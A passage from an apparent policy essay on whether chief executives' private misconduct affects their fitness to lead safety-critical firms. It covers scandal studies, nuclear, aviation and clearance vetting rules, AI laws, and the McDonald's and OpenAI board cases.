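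The researchers see this as evidence of bad character, since a distracted executive might run a company badly but would have no obvious reason to distort its accounts. However, they measured accruals in the year the scandal broke, so the scandal itself may have affected what they found. A company that is losing customers has a new motive to overstate its results, and one already in the news attracts more attention from lawyers and investigators. The Ashley Madison study avoids this problem because its company data end before the leak.

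Scandals are unusually common at companies run by founders or their families. Almost a quarter of the accused chief executives in *Sex, lies, and CEOs* (Hodgson, 2015) were founders. In the draft, 49% of the cases occurred at founder- or family-run companies, well above the usual share for American industrial companies. After adjustment for other differences, family management raised the chance of a reported indiscretion in a given year from about 1.5% to 2.1%. Founders may behave worse because they are hard to dismiss, though reporters may also find them more interesting. Scandals were also more common at companies with large boards, overcommitted directors or directors who had mostly joined under the current chief executive, and such boards are poorly placed to deal with a scandal.

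### Thirty-eight incidents and what boards did

In *Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, the Stanford researchers Larcker and Tayan searched the news from 2000 to 2015 for chief executives whose behaviour was questionable but mostly not illegal, and found 38 incidents with more than ten news references each. In 34% of them, the chief executive had reportedly lied to the board or shareholders about a personal matter, such as a drink-driving offence or a false qualification. Another 21% involved a sexual relationship with a subordinate, contractor or consultant. The rest concerned questionable use of company money (16%), abusive or objectionable behaviour (16%) and offensive public statements (13%).

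The average incident appeared in more than 250 news stories, and the press was still mentioning it 4.9 years later. Share prices fell by 3.1% on average over three days, but the median fall was 1.1%, and shares in 11 of the 38 companies did better than the market. The type of behaviour made no clear difference, though 38 cases are too few to be sure.

Boards responded very differently to similar conduct. Some dismissed a chief executive for a false CV, for example, while others did not. Overall, 58% of the chief executives were dismissed, and only questionable use of money nearly always led to dismissal. The board was known to have started an independent review in 55% of cases. In about a third, it took a milder step, such as cutting a bonus or removing the title of chairman. Two of the dismissed chief executives later returned to the same company, one after a year and the other after three.

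About a third of the companies suffered further consequences, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a major client, and 45% later had a significant governance problem unrelated to the scandal. Larcker and Tayan don't compare these rates with those at companies that had no scandal. Over several years, many large companies face a lawsuit or have to correct their accounts.

### Do chief executives leave five times as often?

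In July 2025 a camera at a Coldplay concert showed Andy Byron, chief executive of the AI company Astronomer, embracing its head of human resources. The clip spread worldwide, and Byron resigned within days. Journalists soon linked the case to a finding that chief executives leave after personal scandals five times as often as after financial ones.

*Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements* (2025), by Aaron Hill, Michael Nalick and colleagues, compared 59 cases of personal misconduct with 324 financial scandals at publicly traded American companies. The cases date from 1997 to 2020, according to the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*, and the personal ones include relationships, drugs, domestic violence, false credentials and derogatory speech. Good business results helped chief executives keep their jobs after a financial scandal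 but did little to protect them after a personal one.

Chief executives cannot literally leave "five times as often" after a personal scandal as after a financial one. In the University of Denver's *Personal scandals sink CEOs faster than financial fraud, research shows*, Nalick writes that roughly half survive a financial scandal, so five times as many departures would exceed 100%. The figure makes sense as a ratio of odds, with the odds of leaving rising from even to five to one (about 83%), or as a ratio of survival rates, with 50% surviving financial scandals and 10% surviving personal ones. On either reading, departures are less than twice as common after a personal scandal.

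The two kinds of scandal also differ in who is to blame. A personal scandal is about the chief executive, but a company may have to correct its accounts because of something the chief executive neither did nor knew about. A fairer comparison would include only financial scandals in which the chief executive was personally at fault.

Nalick adds that personal scandals have been the top cause of dismissal in recent years. A well-known figure from the consulting firm PwC seems to support this but covers much more than private life. PwC found that misconduct and ethical lapses accounted for 39% of 89 forced departures in 2018 (NPR, 2019). Its definition, quoted in Boing Boing's *PwC study* (2019), includes fraud, bribery and environmental disasters, as well as misconduct by other employees.

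Astronomer shows how quickly such a case can end, but it falls outside the study, which stops in 2020 and covers only public companies. The matter was also not purely private, because a head of human resources normally handles complaints about managers, and staff had reason to wonder whether a complaint about the chief executive would get a fair hearing.

### The scandals nobody hears about

All these samples omit scandals that never became public. Researchers could not have counted Byron's, for example, if nobody had pointed a camera at him. The omission distorts some results more than others.

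Evidence from publicly known scandals probably exaggerates how often chief executives lose their jobs over private conduct, because a dismissal is often what makes the conduct public. In March 2025 Rodney McMullen resigned as head of the American grocer Kroger after an investigation into his "personal conduct". Kroger said the conduct had broken its ethics policy but did not involve other employees (Fortune, 2025). The company did not say what the conduct was. If the directors had kept him, the public might never have learned of the investigation.

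Some of the gap that Hill and colleagues found may come from the way cases reach the public. Suppose boards learn of personal misconduct by 200 chief executives. They dismiss 60 and announce the reason, and they quietly keep the other 140, of whom reporters discover 10. The public record then contains 70 scandals and 60 dismissals, a dismissal rate of 86%, although the boards dismissed 30% of the executives whose misconduct they knew about. Financial scandals are less prone to this error because a listed company generally has to publish a correction to its accounts whether or not the chief executive stays.

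Comparisons between companies can instead understate the effect of a scandal. Cline and colleagues point out that their comparison group must include executives with undiscovered scandals, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. They also checked whether boards leak scandals to get rid of executives who are doing badly, and found no sign of it.

The share-price results apply only to conduct that became public. In the draft, the average indiscretion had gone on for about two and a half years before disclosure, and it could not have damaged public trust in the company during that time. A board that cared only about reputation would therefore have a reason to help keep the secret. Doing so would be reckless at a company with dangerous technology, because the executive could be blackmailed.

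### Should the loudest critics decide?

Public anger should not be enough to make private conduct relevant, because the loudest critics would then decide who is fit to run a company. A competitor could make one chief executive unfit through publicity, while another who had done the same thing unnoticed would remain fit. Popular support would also have to count, but the campaign for Huang's return to Nvidia did not show that he had been honest with his board.

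The research on share prices strengthens this objection. *Sex, Lies and Indiscretions by Executives Can Cost Their Firms Millions* (2018), from Drexel University, where Walkling teaches, reports that scandals cost less in "shady" industries, whose companies are less likely to comply with federal rules, and that investors there were less surprised. A board that judged misconduct by the share-price reaction would hold its chief executive to a lower standard if the company already had a bad reputation.

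Investors also seem to care little about harm to outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss reflected damage to their reputations. By contrast, earlier research cited in the 2013 draft found that investors cut the value of companies that committed fraud by more than seven times the average legal penalty. A likely explanation is that fraud harms the investors who set the share price, while pollution mostly harms other people. The share price is therefore a poor guide to a chief executive's fitness at a company whose worst mistakes would kill people who don't own its shares.

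Those who favor removing the chief executive reply that trust is an asset that directors have to protect even if they disagree with the public. If a third of an airline's passengers stop flying with it because its chief executive got divorced, the airline will be short of money even though the passengers are being unreasonable.

This reply justifies removal only if removal restores the trust, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hodgson reports that companies that dismissed an accused chief executive performed as badly as those that did not. According to the Mississippi State summary, a company's value often recovers after it disciplines an executive. In Larcker and Tayan's sample, share prices hardly moved when boards announced dismissals.

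Directors can reduce the influence of loud critics by judging lost trust from cancelled contracts and resignations rather than from thousands of angry posts by people who were never customers. The company can still lose business from customers who are prejudiced and act on it.

### The trust of regulators and safety staff

A customer who dislikes a chief executive can buy from someone else, and the company loses a sale. But a regulator has to decide how far to rely on what the company reports, and an engineer has to decide whether to report bad news to senior management. If either stops trusting the chief executive's word, the company may become more dangerous as well as less profitable.

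The closest evidence on overseers concerns auditors, who check a company's accounts. Christensen, Cline and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Auditors View Off-the-Clock Misbehavior by Company Leadership as a Signal* that auditors charged higher fees and were more likely to resign in the year allegations of off-the-clock misbehavior by company leaders became public. The auditors' extra work partly offset the link between scandals and unreliable accounts, so an overseer's loss of trust can make a company safer if it leads to more checking. A regulator might similarly send more inspectors.

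Auditors reacted more strongly to dishonesty and sexual misconduct than to violence or substance abuse, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. That order makes sense for someone checking accounts, though a nuclear inspector might worry more about drinking. Auditors also reacted less when the client was important to their own income. Governments that depend on a single supplier of advanced chips or rockets may be tempted to do the same.

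None of these researchers measured whether safety staff stop reporting problems after a scandal, but they plausibly could. An engineer who finds a possible crack in a cooling pipe may hesitate to report it to a chief executive known to have lied to the company's lawyer. Staff who have seen colleagues dismissed under a rule that the chief executive broke without penalty may conclude that other rules are optional too. Staff may also learn of the misconduct before the directors do. In Corporate Board Member's *Why A CEO's Personal Life Matters To The Company*, Larcker describes a case in which people discussed a chief executive's affair on social media six to nine months before the board found out.

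The trust of engineers and inspectors deserves more weight than general popularity. It is also harder for a publicity campaign to destroy, because it depends mainly on whether the chief executive tells the truth and follows the rules. But engineers and inspectors can also be prejudiced. If some of them refused to report faults to a chief executive because he was gay, the danger would be real, but the board should deal with the staff who withheld safety information and keep him in his job.

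## What nuclear, aviation and defence rules ask about private life

People who want a stricter standard for the leaders of safety-critical companies can point to industries that already examine private lives. American nuclear plants check their guards' debts, airline pilots need "good moral character", and people who handle military secrets have to disclose close foreign friendships. Most of these rules depend on what a person can enter, operate or read, so they don't always cover the chief executive.

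### Access to a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires operators to make sure that certain people are "trustworthy and reliable". *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers anyone who enters the protected parts of a plant without an escort and anyone who could affect its safety or security electronically, even remotely. It also covers guards and the officials who decide on other people's access.

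Applicants must consent to the investigation. The operator then checks their identity, their last three years of employment, their credit history and their criminal record. It also asks referees about the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness, but the referees cannot be relatives or anyone who lives with the applicant. Applicants also take a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose scores raise concern, and everyone in the most critical jobs, such as reactor operators. The rule lists no questions about sex or marriage.

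The checks continue after someone gets access. Staff must promptly report an arrest, a criminal charge or a court appearance, and an official must reconsider their access the same day. Staff don't have to report speeding tickets, although research on executives has linked even traffic offences to fraud. Colleagues learn to recognise and report worrying behaviour. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three years for critical jobs.

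Falsifying personal history or failing to report an arrest is enough for someone to lose access to a nuclear plant. They can learn the reasons, add information and ask for an independent internal review, but they are kept out in the meantime.

This rule does not cover a chief executive who works at head office, visits the plant only with an escort and cannot operate it remotely, unless the company chooses to include them. An engineer who reports a possible crack in a cooling pipe has probably been through all these checks, but the chief executive who decides what to do about it may have been through none.

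Separate fitness-for-duty rules cover impairment. One of them, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Performance objectives*, includes among its objectives reasonable assurance that people are not "mentally or physically impaired from any cause" that affects their work. Legal drugs and illness therefore count as well as illegal drugs. Operators test staff for drugs and alcohol before giving them access, at random, when there is cause for suspicion, and after certain incidents.

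At existing plants, these rules also mainly cover people with access to the site or a role in an emergency. For reactors licensed under Part 53, the NRC's new framework, the eCFR's *FFD program applicability to categories of individuals* requires fitness-for-duty programmes to include people without site access who "make decisions and/or direct actions regarding plant safety and security". A chief executive who orders a reactor to keep running would seem to fit that description.

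The NRC may soon give operators more freedom over how they run their checks. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes replacing prescriptive security rules, including those on access, with rules based on performance and risk.

### Character and the nuclear licence

The NRC can also consider the integrity of a company's managers when it decides on a licence, but it requires a link between the alleged misconduct and the licence.

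In the 1990s a citizens' group opposed a 20-year renewal of the licence for a research reactor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The group alleged that the reactor's director had withheld information from the NRC about a 1987 radioactive contamination incident and retaliated against someone who reported it. The director still ran the reactor and had since gained more authority over the radiation safety office. NRC investigators had reached no firm conclusion about the alleged harassment, but they found that two technicians had lost their jobs partly for discussing safety concerns with the agency.

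The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1995) held that allegations about integrity must "relate directly to the proposed licensing action". The commissioners called the question a close one but let a group pursue its claim that a reactor's director had hidden safety problems and that staff feared reprisals. If true, this would bear on whether the reactor could run safely for another 20 years. The commissioners did not decide whether the claim was true.

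In January 2021 the NRC rejected a challenge from Riverkeeper, an environmental group that opposed transferring the licences for the Indian Point nuclear plant, near New York City, to subsidiaries of Holtec. One of Riverkeeper's complaints concerned an application for state tax credits that Holtec's chief executive had signed in 2014. The application did not disclose that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had temporarily barred Holtec from its contracts. Holtec said the omission was inadvertent.

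The NRC found no "direct and obvious link" between the tax application and the subsidiaries' qualifications to hold the licences. It said successful challenges had generally concerned senior officers or directors of the licensed organisation itself, who had some direct authority over the licensed work. Holtec's chief executive ran the parent company. The commissioners said they would consider any findings by New Jersey's investigators that bore on Holtec's nuclear work.

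Riverkeeper's complaint was about business conduct, so a complaint about purely private conduct would presumably have been even less likely to succeed. But the NRC's distinction is open to criticism, because the head of a parent company can usually choose a subsidiary's managers and set its budget. A company could shield its most powerful person from this kind of challenge by holding the licence through a subsidiary.

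### Pilots and "good moral character"

The captain of an American airliner needs an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of pilot's licence. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 61.153, applicants must "be of good moral character", a condition that does not apply to the lower grades. Ready For Takeoff Podcast's *Good Moral Character* quotes guidance for Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors to ask about felony convictions and to inquire further if there are any. The FAA's lawyers advised in 1979 that a conviction alone is not enough to refuse a certificate, and that officials should also weigh the kind of crime, how often it happened and how it relates to a pilot's responsibilities.

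In practice, much depends on whether the pilot deceived anyone, even though the phrase sounds like a general judgment of character. The FAA revoked the airline certificate of a pilot who had gone to prison for evading income tax. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, reversed the revocation in its *Opinion and Order* (1993). The board noted that he had been open about his belief that the tax was unlawful and had covered his tax forms with protests. It added that his views might be indefensible, but he had not tried to mislead the government. Two of the board's five members did not join the decision.

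The board contrasted him with a pilot who had falsely claimed American citizenship on three applications to register aircraft. That pilot did lack good moral character, because he had knowingly and repeatedly given the government false information that mattered to its decision. In another case, the NTSB upheld the revocation of all of a pilot's certificates for a false statement on a medical application. Lying to the regulator ended these careers, as it did Frensham's and Staley's in British finance.

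The FAA's lawyer had also argued that someone who ignored tax law might ignore air traffic control. The NTSB replied that if the FAA really feared this, it would have tried to stop the pilot from flying altogether. Instead, the FAA had offered him a commercial pilot's certificate. By similar reasoning, if directors call a chief executive a danger to safety but leave that person's access and authority unchanged while they arrange a departure, safety may not be their real concern.

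The rules on drink and drugs are more specific. Under 14 CFR 61.15, pilots must tell the FAA within 60 days if they are convicted of drink-driving or lose their driving licence for it. They can lose their pilot certificate for a second incident within three years, or for a drug conviction. Shackelford's *Lack of Qualification May Be Rebuttable in FAR 61.15(a) Revocation Proceeding* describes a private pilot who lost his certificate after two federal drug convictions, despite arguing that he had been rehabilitated. The drink-driving rule has better support than most judgments of character, since pilots with a history of drink-driving crash more often.

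None of this applies to an airline chief executive who doesn't fly. However, a new American airline must satisfy the Department of Transportation that it is fit to operate. The department considers its management, finances and willingness to obey the law. Under 14 CFR Part 204, the airline must describe any charges of fraud or other felonies brought against its key personnel, including the chief executive, in the previous ten years. This fitness test applies to leaders, but it mostly concerns crime and regulatory history and does not cover lawful private conduct.

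### What security clearances cover

People who need access to American military or intelligence secrets face the most personal questions. They fill in a long form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, criminal record and much else. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Since 2017, officials have judged the results under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). Four of its 13 guidelines cover most of the private conduct discussed so far.

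| Guideline | What raises concern | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Close ties to people abroad or foreign citizens that could lead to pressure or divided loyalties | Casual or infrequent contact; prompt reporting; ties too weak to create a conflict |
| Sexual behaviour | Crimes, compulsive behaviour, poor discretion, or anything that exposes the person to coercion | The behaviour is private, consensual and discreet, or no longer gives anyone a hold over the person |
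| Drugs | Illegal use or misuse of prescription drugs | Use was long ago or unlikely to recur; the person has admitted it and stopped |
| Personal conduct | Lying or leaving things out during vetting; hiding conduct that others could exploit | The person corrected the record promptly, before anyone confronted them, or removed the vulnerability |

SEAD 4 forbids officials to hold sexual orientation in itself against anyone, and it does not treat adultery as disqualifying. The guidelines are mainly about whether someone could be coerced and can be trusted with secrets. Being discreet about an affair therefore counts in a person's favour, but keeping it secret exposes them to blackmail.

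Officials then make a "whole person" assessment. They consider how serious the conduct was, how recent and how frequent, how old the person was at the time, whether they acted voluntarily and why, whether they have changed, and whether it could happen again or expose them to pressure. This allows more leniency than a fixed list of offences would, but two officials can weigh the same facts differently and reach inconsistent decisions. SEAD 4 requires them to resolve doubts in favour of national security.

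This is close to a nexus test, except that officials put the same questions to everyone who needs access, without waiting for a sign of trouble. People with clearances must also keep reporting certain things, including continuing relationships with foreign citizens that involve affection or intimacy. A cleared chief executive who began an affair with a foreign citizen working for a customer would therefore normally have to tell a security officer, even if no spouse or journalist knew.

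Vetting misses people too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow for much of two decades while appearing to be a devout family man.

### When the chief executive needs a clearance

A company also needs its own clearance before it can do classified work. Under 32 CFR Part 117, its senior management official, the person with ultimate authority over the cleared operation, must hold a personal clearance at the same level. At a standalone company, this is usually the chief executive. If that person loses the clearance, the company must appoint someone else to the role or risk losing classified contracts.

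Here the law does apply to the head of the company. The post itself requires a clearance, even if someone else does all the classified work, because its holder can give orders to the people who guard the secrets.

Large companies can sometimes avoid the requirement. A board can formally exclude other directors and officers from classified information, so that they need no clearance. A parent company can do the same while a subsidiary handles the classified work under its own cleared manager. The head of a technology group could therefore remain unvetted while one of its subsidiaries worked for the military.

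Agencies can misuse their power to refuse a clearance, as many people believe happened in the Oppenheimer hearing. Courts offer limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally leave the merits to the agencies.

### NASA's review of SpaceX and Boeing

In September 2018 Elon Musk smoked marijuana during an interview on Joe Rogan's podcast. The drug was legal in California, where they recorded the interview, but not under federal law. SpaceX and Boeing were then building capsules to carry NASA's astronauts. Two months later The Washington Post reported that Musk's behaviour had prompted NASA to order safety reviews of both companies.

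NASA set out to examine workplace culture at the companies, not to judge Musk's character. Officials planned to interview hundreds of people at all levels about working hours, attitudes to safety and whether staff felt able to raise concerns. NASA also wanted to confirm that the companies were keeping their workplaces free of drugs, as federal contractors must. Jim Bridenstine, who then led the agency, said that the podcast had not inspired confidence and that he wanted to know what sort of culture had led to inappropriate behaviour.

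Musk remained chief executive of SpaceX, which kept its contract and launched its first astronauts in May 2020. He later said he had agreed to random drug tests for three years at NASA's request, and that they had found nothing.

The review went less deep at Boeing. After a software error kept Boeing's capsule from reaching the International Space Station on an uncrewed test flight in December 2019, NASA acknowledged that its earlier review had been more limited and announced a fuller assessment of the company's safety culture, with employee interviews. A SpaceX capsule had also exploded during a ground test in April 2019, with nobody aboard. Neither failure had any known connection with drugs, and drug use on a podcast was a poor guide to which company needed closer inspection.

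NASA was right to examine the organisations and not only Musk, but wrong to look harder at the company with the more embarrassing chief executive. A customer or regulator that wants to know whether engineers can report bad news should ask the engineers at every supplier.

### AI laws have no personal fitness test

None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York sets a test of personal fitness for company leaders.

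The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement applies to the people who supervise a system and does not cover the chief executive's private life.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It protects employees who raise concerns and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Both laws require candour only about the technology. A company whose chief executive had lied to the board about an affair could still comply if its safety reports were accurate and on time.

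Under export controls, officials approve or refuse chip designers' sales according to the product, the buyer and how the product will be used. They can bar people who have broken the rules from taking part in exports, but they do not vet the character of a chip company's chief executive beforehand. AI and chip companies come under the clearance rules only if they take on classified work.

### Would these rules suit AI and chip companies?

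Nuclear, aviation and defence rules support the view that dangerous work justifies more questions about private life, but they give much less support to the idea that running an important company is enough.

| Rule | Why it applies to someone | When it reaches a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear access | Entry to the plant or electronic control of it | Only with such access, or if the company chooses |
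| Nuclear fitness for duty | Site access, an emergency role or, at Part 53 plants, safety decisions | At Part 53 plants, if they direct safety or security |
| Pilot certification | Flying | Only if they fly |
| Airline fitness | A key post at the airline | Yes, mainly on criminal and regulatory history |
| Security clearance | Access to secrets, or being the senior management official | Usually at a single cleared company; a parent company's can be excluded |

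Technology companies could fairly easily adapt these access rules to guard against theft or misuse of their technology. An AI company's most valuable secrets include its model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Someone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A chip company's designs are comparably valuable. Either company could vet everyone who can copy these files or switch off the controls that protect them, much as nuclear operators vet people who can affect a plant remotely. A chief executive with that access would answer the same questions as an engineer with it, or could give up the access if the questions seemed too intrusive.

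Someone can fail an access rule without losing their job, which makes the rule more humane than a general test of character. Allowing this is also consistent with the argument for depending less on any one leader.

A chief executive can do great harm without access to sensitive files, for example by releasing a dangerous model too early, cutting the safety budget or misleading a government about what a model can do. Access rules are designed to screen out saboteurs, spies and people unfit to operate machinery, so they would prevent little of this. The NRC's rule for decision-makers at Part 53 plants comes closer, because it applies to people with authority over the plant, whether or not they have physical access. Even so, fitness-for-duty rules mostly cover drink, drugs and illness, and would not stop a sober, healthy chief executive from making reckless decisions.

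The older rules also depend on institutions that AI and chip companies lack. Nuclear operators can obtain criminal records through federal fingerprint checks, and they have detailed standards to follow and inspectors who check their work. A company that vetted its own leaders would have to write its own definition of "trustworthy", and its security staff would have to judge the person who ultimately controls their careers. Someone outside the company, or at least someone who reports only to the independent directors, would need to vet the chief executive.

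AI and chip companies would also have trouble copying the clearance guidelines on foreign ties in full. They employ many immigrants, and plenty of their American-born staff have foreign spouses or parents. A strict rule could exclude a large part of the workforce, including people who are good at making the technology safe. The guidelines avoid automatic exclusion by having officials assess what the tie is and whether anyone could exploit it, but a private company doesn't have the trained officials or the access to intelligence needed to do this.

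The most useful thing for a board to copy is probably how people are questioned under these systems. Nuclear staff and people with clearances know in advance what they must report, and the requirements are the same for everyone in the same position. A board could turn the disclosure duties in a chief executive's contract into a yearly set of questions, and add one about medical treatment that affects the executive's ability to make urgent decisions. These questions would cover the flight-control chief executive's gambling debt, which a credit check might well miss because no bank was involved.

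## Can boards find the facts and judge them fairly?

A yearly set of questions protects a company only if the chief executive answers truthfully. If something later contradicts an answer, the directors have to investigate the person who runs the company, often while reporters are calling, and then decide what to do. American law gives them little guidance on either task.

### What the McDonald's rulings require of officers

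In January 2023, in a case against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers, and not only directors, have an oversight duty. According to the law firm Goodwin (2023), this was the first Delaware decision to say so expressly. The scope of the duty depends on the job. A chief executive must watch for serious risks across the whole company, while a head of human resources must set up a way to learn about problems with staff and deal with warning signs or report them upward. If a warning sign is bad enough, officers may have to report it even if it is outside their own area. Shareholders must prove that the officer acted in bad faith, as they must in oversight claims against directors.

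The shareholders alleged that Fairhurst had sexually harassed employees himself, including at a staff party in 2018. Taking the allegations as true at that stage, the judge thought it reasonable to infer that an officer who harassed people had consciously ignored similar behaviour by others. The judge also held that harassment is in itself a breach of the duty of loyalty, because a harasser acts for selfish reasons and not in the company's interests.

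No trial tested the allegations. Shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must first ask its board to bring the case, unless they can show that asking would be futile. The McDonald's shareholders lost their argument for futility in March 2023, when their claims against the directors failed. The judge then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst as well (Laster, 2023, *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*).

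The ruling on harassment concerns conduct towards the company's own staff, so it does not apply to most private conduct. An executive who has an affair with a neighbour is not using the post or harming anyone the company employs, even though the affair, like harassment, serves the executive and not the company. Giving a lover a company contract would be much closer to the disloyalty the judge described.

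### Can shareholders sue over a damaged reputation?

Directors are generally not liable just because they let a chief executive's private conduct damage the company's reputation, though some critics of lenient boards suggest they are. The McDonald's shareholders listed a damaged reputation among the company's losses, but they also had to show that the directors themselves had acted in bad faith.

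Courts have rejected such claims for different reasons. In *Beam v. Stewart* the judge found that the directors had no duty to monitor a founder's personal affairs. The McDonald's claim got further and failed only because the directors had responded to the warning signs.

Shareholders cannot easily win by alleging carelessness instead. McDonald's founding documents protect its directors from paying damages for breaches of their duty of care, so the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the directors would not be liable even if they had investigated their chief executive badly. Companies may also insure and indemnify directors, according to the law professor Lin. He quotes the 1996 ruling that created the oversight duty, in which the court called oversight claims possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

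A suit would have a better chance if directors knew of a serious danger and deliberately did nothing. If intelligence officials warned a chipmaker's board that a foreign state had leverage over its chief executive, and the directors agreed to keep the warning out of the minutes, shareholders could argue that the board had consciously ignored a threat to the company. The decision to ignore the warning would be the breach, and the damage to the company's reputation would help shareholders show a loss.

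These rules discourage directors from investigating thoroughly, because they may find facts that they cannot lawfully ignore, and a careless investigation leaves them fairly safe. Boards that investigate well usually do so for other reasons, such as fear of the press or of regulators.

### What investors are entitled to know

Disclosure rules mostly leave out private life too. One rule requires companies to report transactions above $120,000 in which an executive or a "related person" has a material interest. Because the rule defines related persons mainly by family and household, it would normally cover a contract with a firm owned by the chief executive's spouse but might not cover one with a secret lover's employer.

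Other rules depend on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. Lin finds no clear precedents for applying this test to private life. Even when a fact is material, a company generally has to disclose it only if a specific rule requires it or if silence would make the company's other statements misleading.

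The SEC said in 1964 that insiders who ask the public for money must "relinquish various areas of privacy", but neither it nor the courts have clearly defined those areas. As a result, boards have handled similar facts very differently. In the early 1990s Time Warner put out misleading information about the cancer of its chief executive, Steve Ross, until he died. In 2000 Warren Buffett of Berkshire Hathaway announced routine surgery to remove benign polyps.

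Lin wants companies to stop using nondisclosure agreements by default when they settle allegations against executives, and to publish yearly statistics on misconduct complaints. Fewer secret settlements would help directors as well as investors, because a board cannot see a pattern if managers settle each complaint separately and quietly. But some accusers want secrecy for their own sake, so companies would need to let them ask for it.

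### How McDonald's settled too early

On 17 October 2019 McDonald's directors learned that Stephen Easterbrook was in a relationship with an employee. The next day they told outside lawyers to investigate. The lawyers questioned Easterbrook and the employee but did not search his company email or his devices. He denied relationships with any other employees, and the lawyers accepted his answer. They reported back after eight days, and on 1 November the board approved his dismissal without cause. The company valued the package he received at $47.5 million, more than 90% of it in shares.

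The directors sensibly wanted to limit disruption and avoid a legal fight they might lose if they dismissed Easterbrook for cause. But they mistakenly relied on his word while investigating him, when they could have checked it against the company's records.

In July 2020 an employee reported that Easterbrook had had another relationship at the company. The board then ordered a fuller investigation, which found at least three relationships with employees beyond the one the board already knew about, with evidence in his company email. He had granted two of these employees shares worth hundreds of thousands of dollars around the time their relationships with him began. The grants bear on fitness more than the relationships do, because they suggest that he used shareholders' money for private ends.

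McDonald's sued Easterbrook that August, alleging that he had lied to the investigators and deleted evidence from his phone. He replied that the directors had known or should have known about the relationships. In December 2021 he settled and agreed to return or forfeit cash and shares worth $105 million. He admitted that he had "failed at times to uphold McDonald's values" but did not withdraw his claim about the directors.

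The SEC (2023) found that Easterbrook had misled investors, because he knew or should have known that his silence would affect what McDonald's told them about his departure. It fined him $400,000 and barred him for five years from serving as an officer or director of a public company. It also found that McDonald's should have told investors that it had chosen to treat the dismissal as "without cause", but did not fine the company, citing its cooperation. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

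McDonald's got back more than twice what it had thought Easterbrook's package was worth, but the recovery took two years and began only because an employee came forward eight months after he left. The directors could have dismissed him just as quickly on safer terms, by holding back the shares until the lawyers had searched his email and making the whole package conditional on his answers being true.

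### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had the opposite problem in November 2023. They had collected a good deal of evidence about their chief executive, Sam Altman, but had not confronted him with it. The case concerned his candour at work, not his private life.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he was not "consistently candid" with directors and that this hindered their work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest, and the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). The board agreed to take him back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had helped organise the dismissal, said he regretted his part in it.

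Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported in March 2024 that the lawyers criticised the old board for acting without letting Altman respond and for failing to foresee the upheaval. They concluded that the directors had "broad discretion" to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Delaware law similarly permits directors to take some actions that it does not require.

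The review also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat as a director. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Fortune noted that it did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the old directors had been right.

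More detail came out in 2026. In April The New Yorker described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Several former colleagues then testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor.

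*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, cited a "pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and resistance to oversight rather than a single cause. It also reports that Sutskever confirmed writing to the board in 2023 about a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he later supported Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction. Sutskever spent a year gathering evidence for the 52-page document, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

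Altman rejected this description and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He said there had been misunderstandings and criticised how the board had removed him. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal.

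The testimony deserves some weight because three people who had worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts under oath. Sutskever also wrote his document before the dismissal, so hindsight did not shape it. But Sutskever later founded another AI company, and WilmerHale's lawyers, who had seen far more documents than the public, did not think the conduct required removal. Even if the evidence is accurate, it doesn't show whether Altman misled the board about anything that affected safety.

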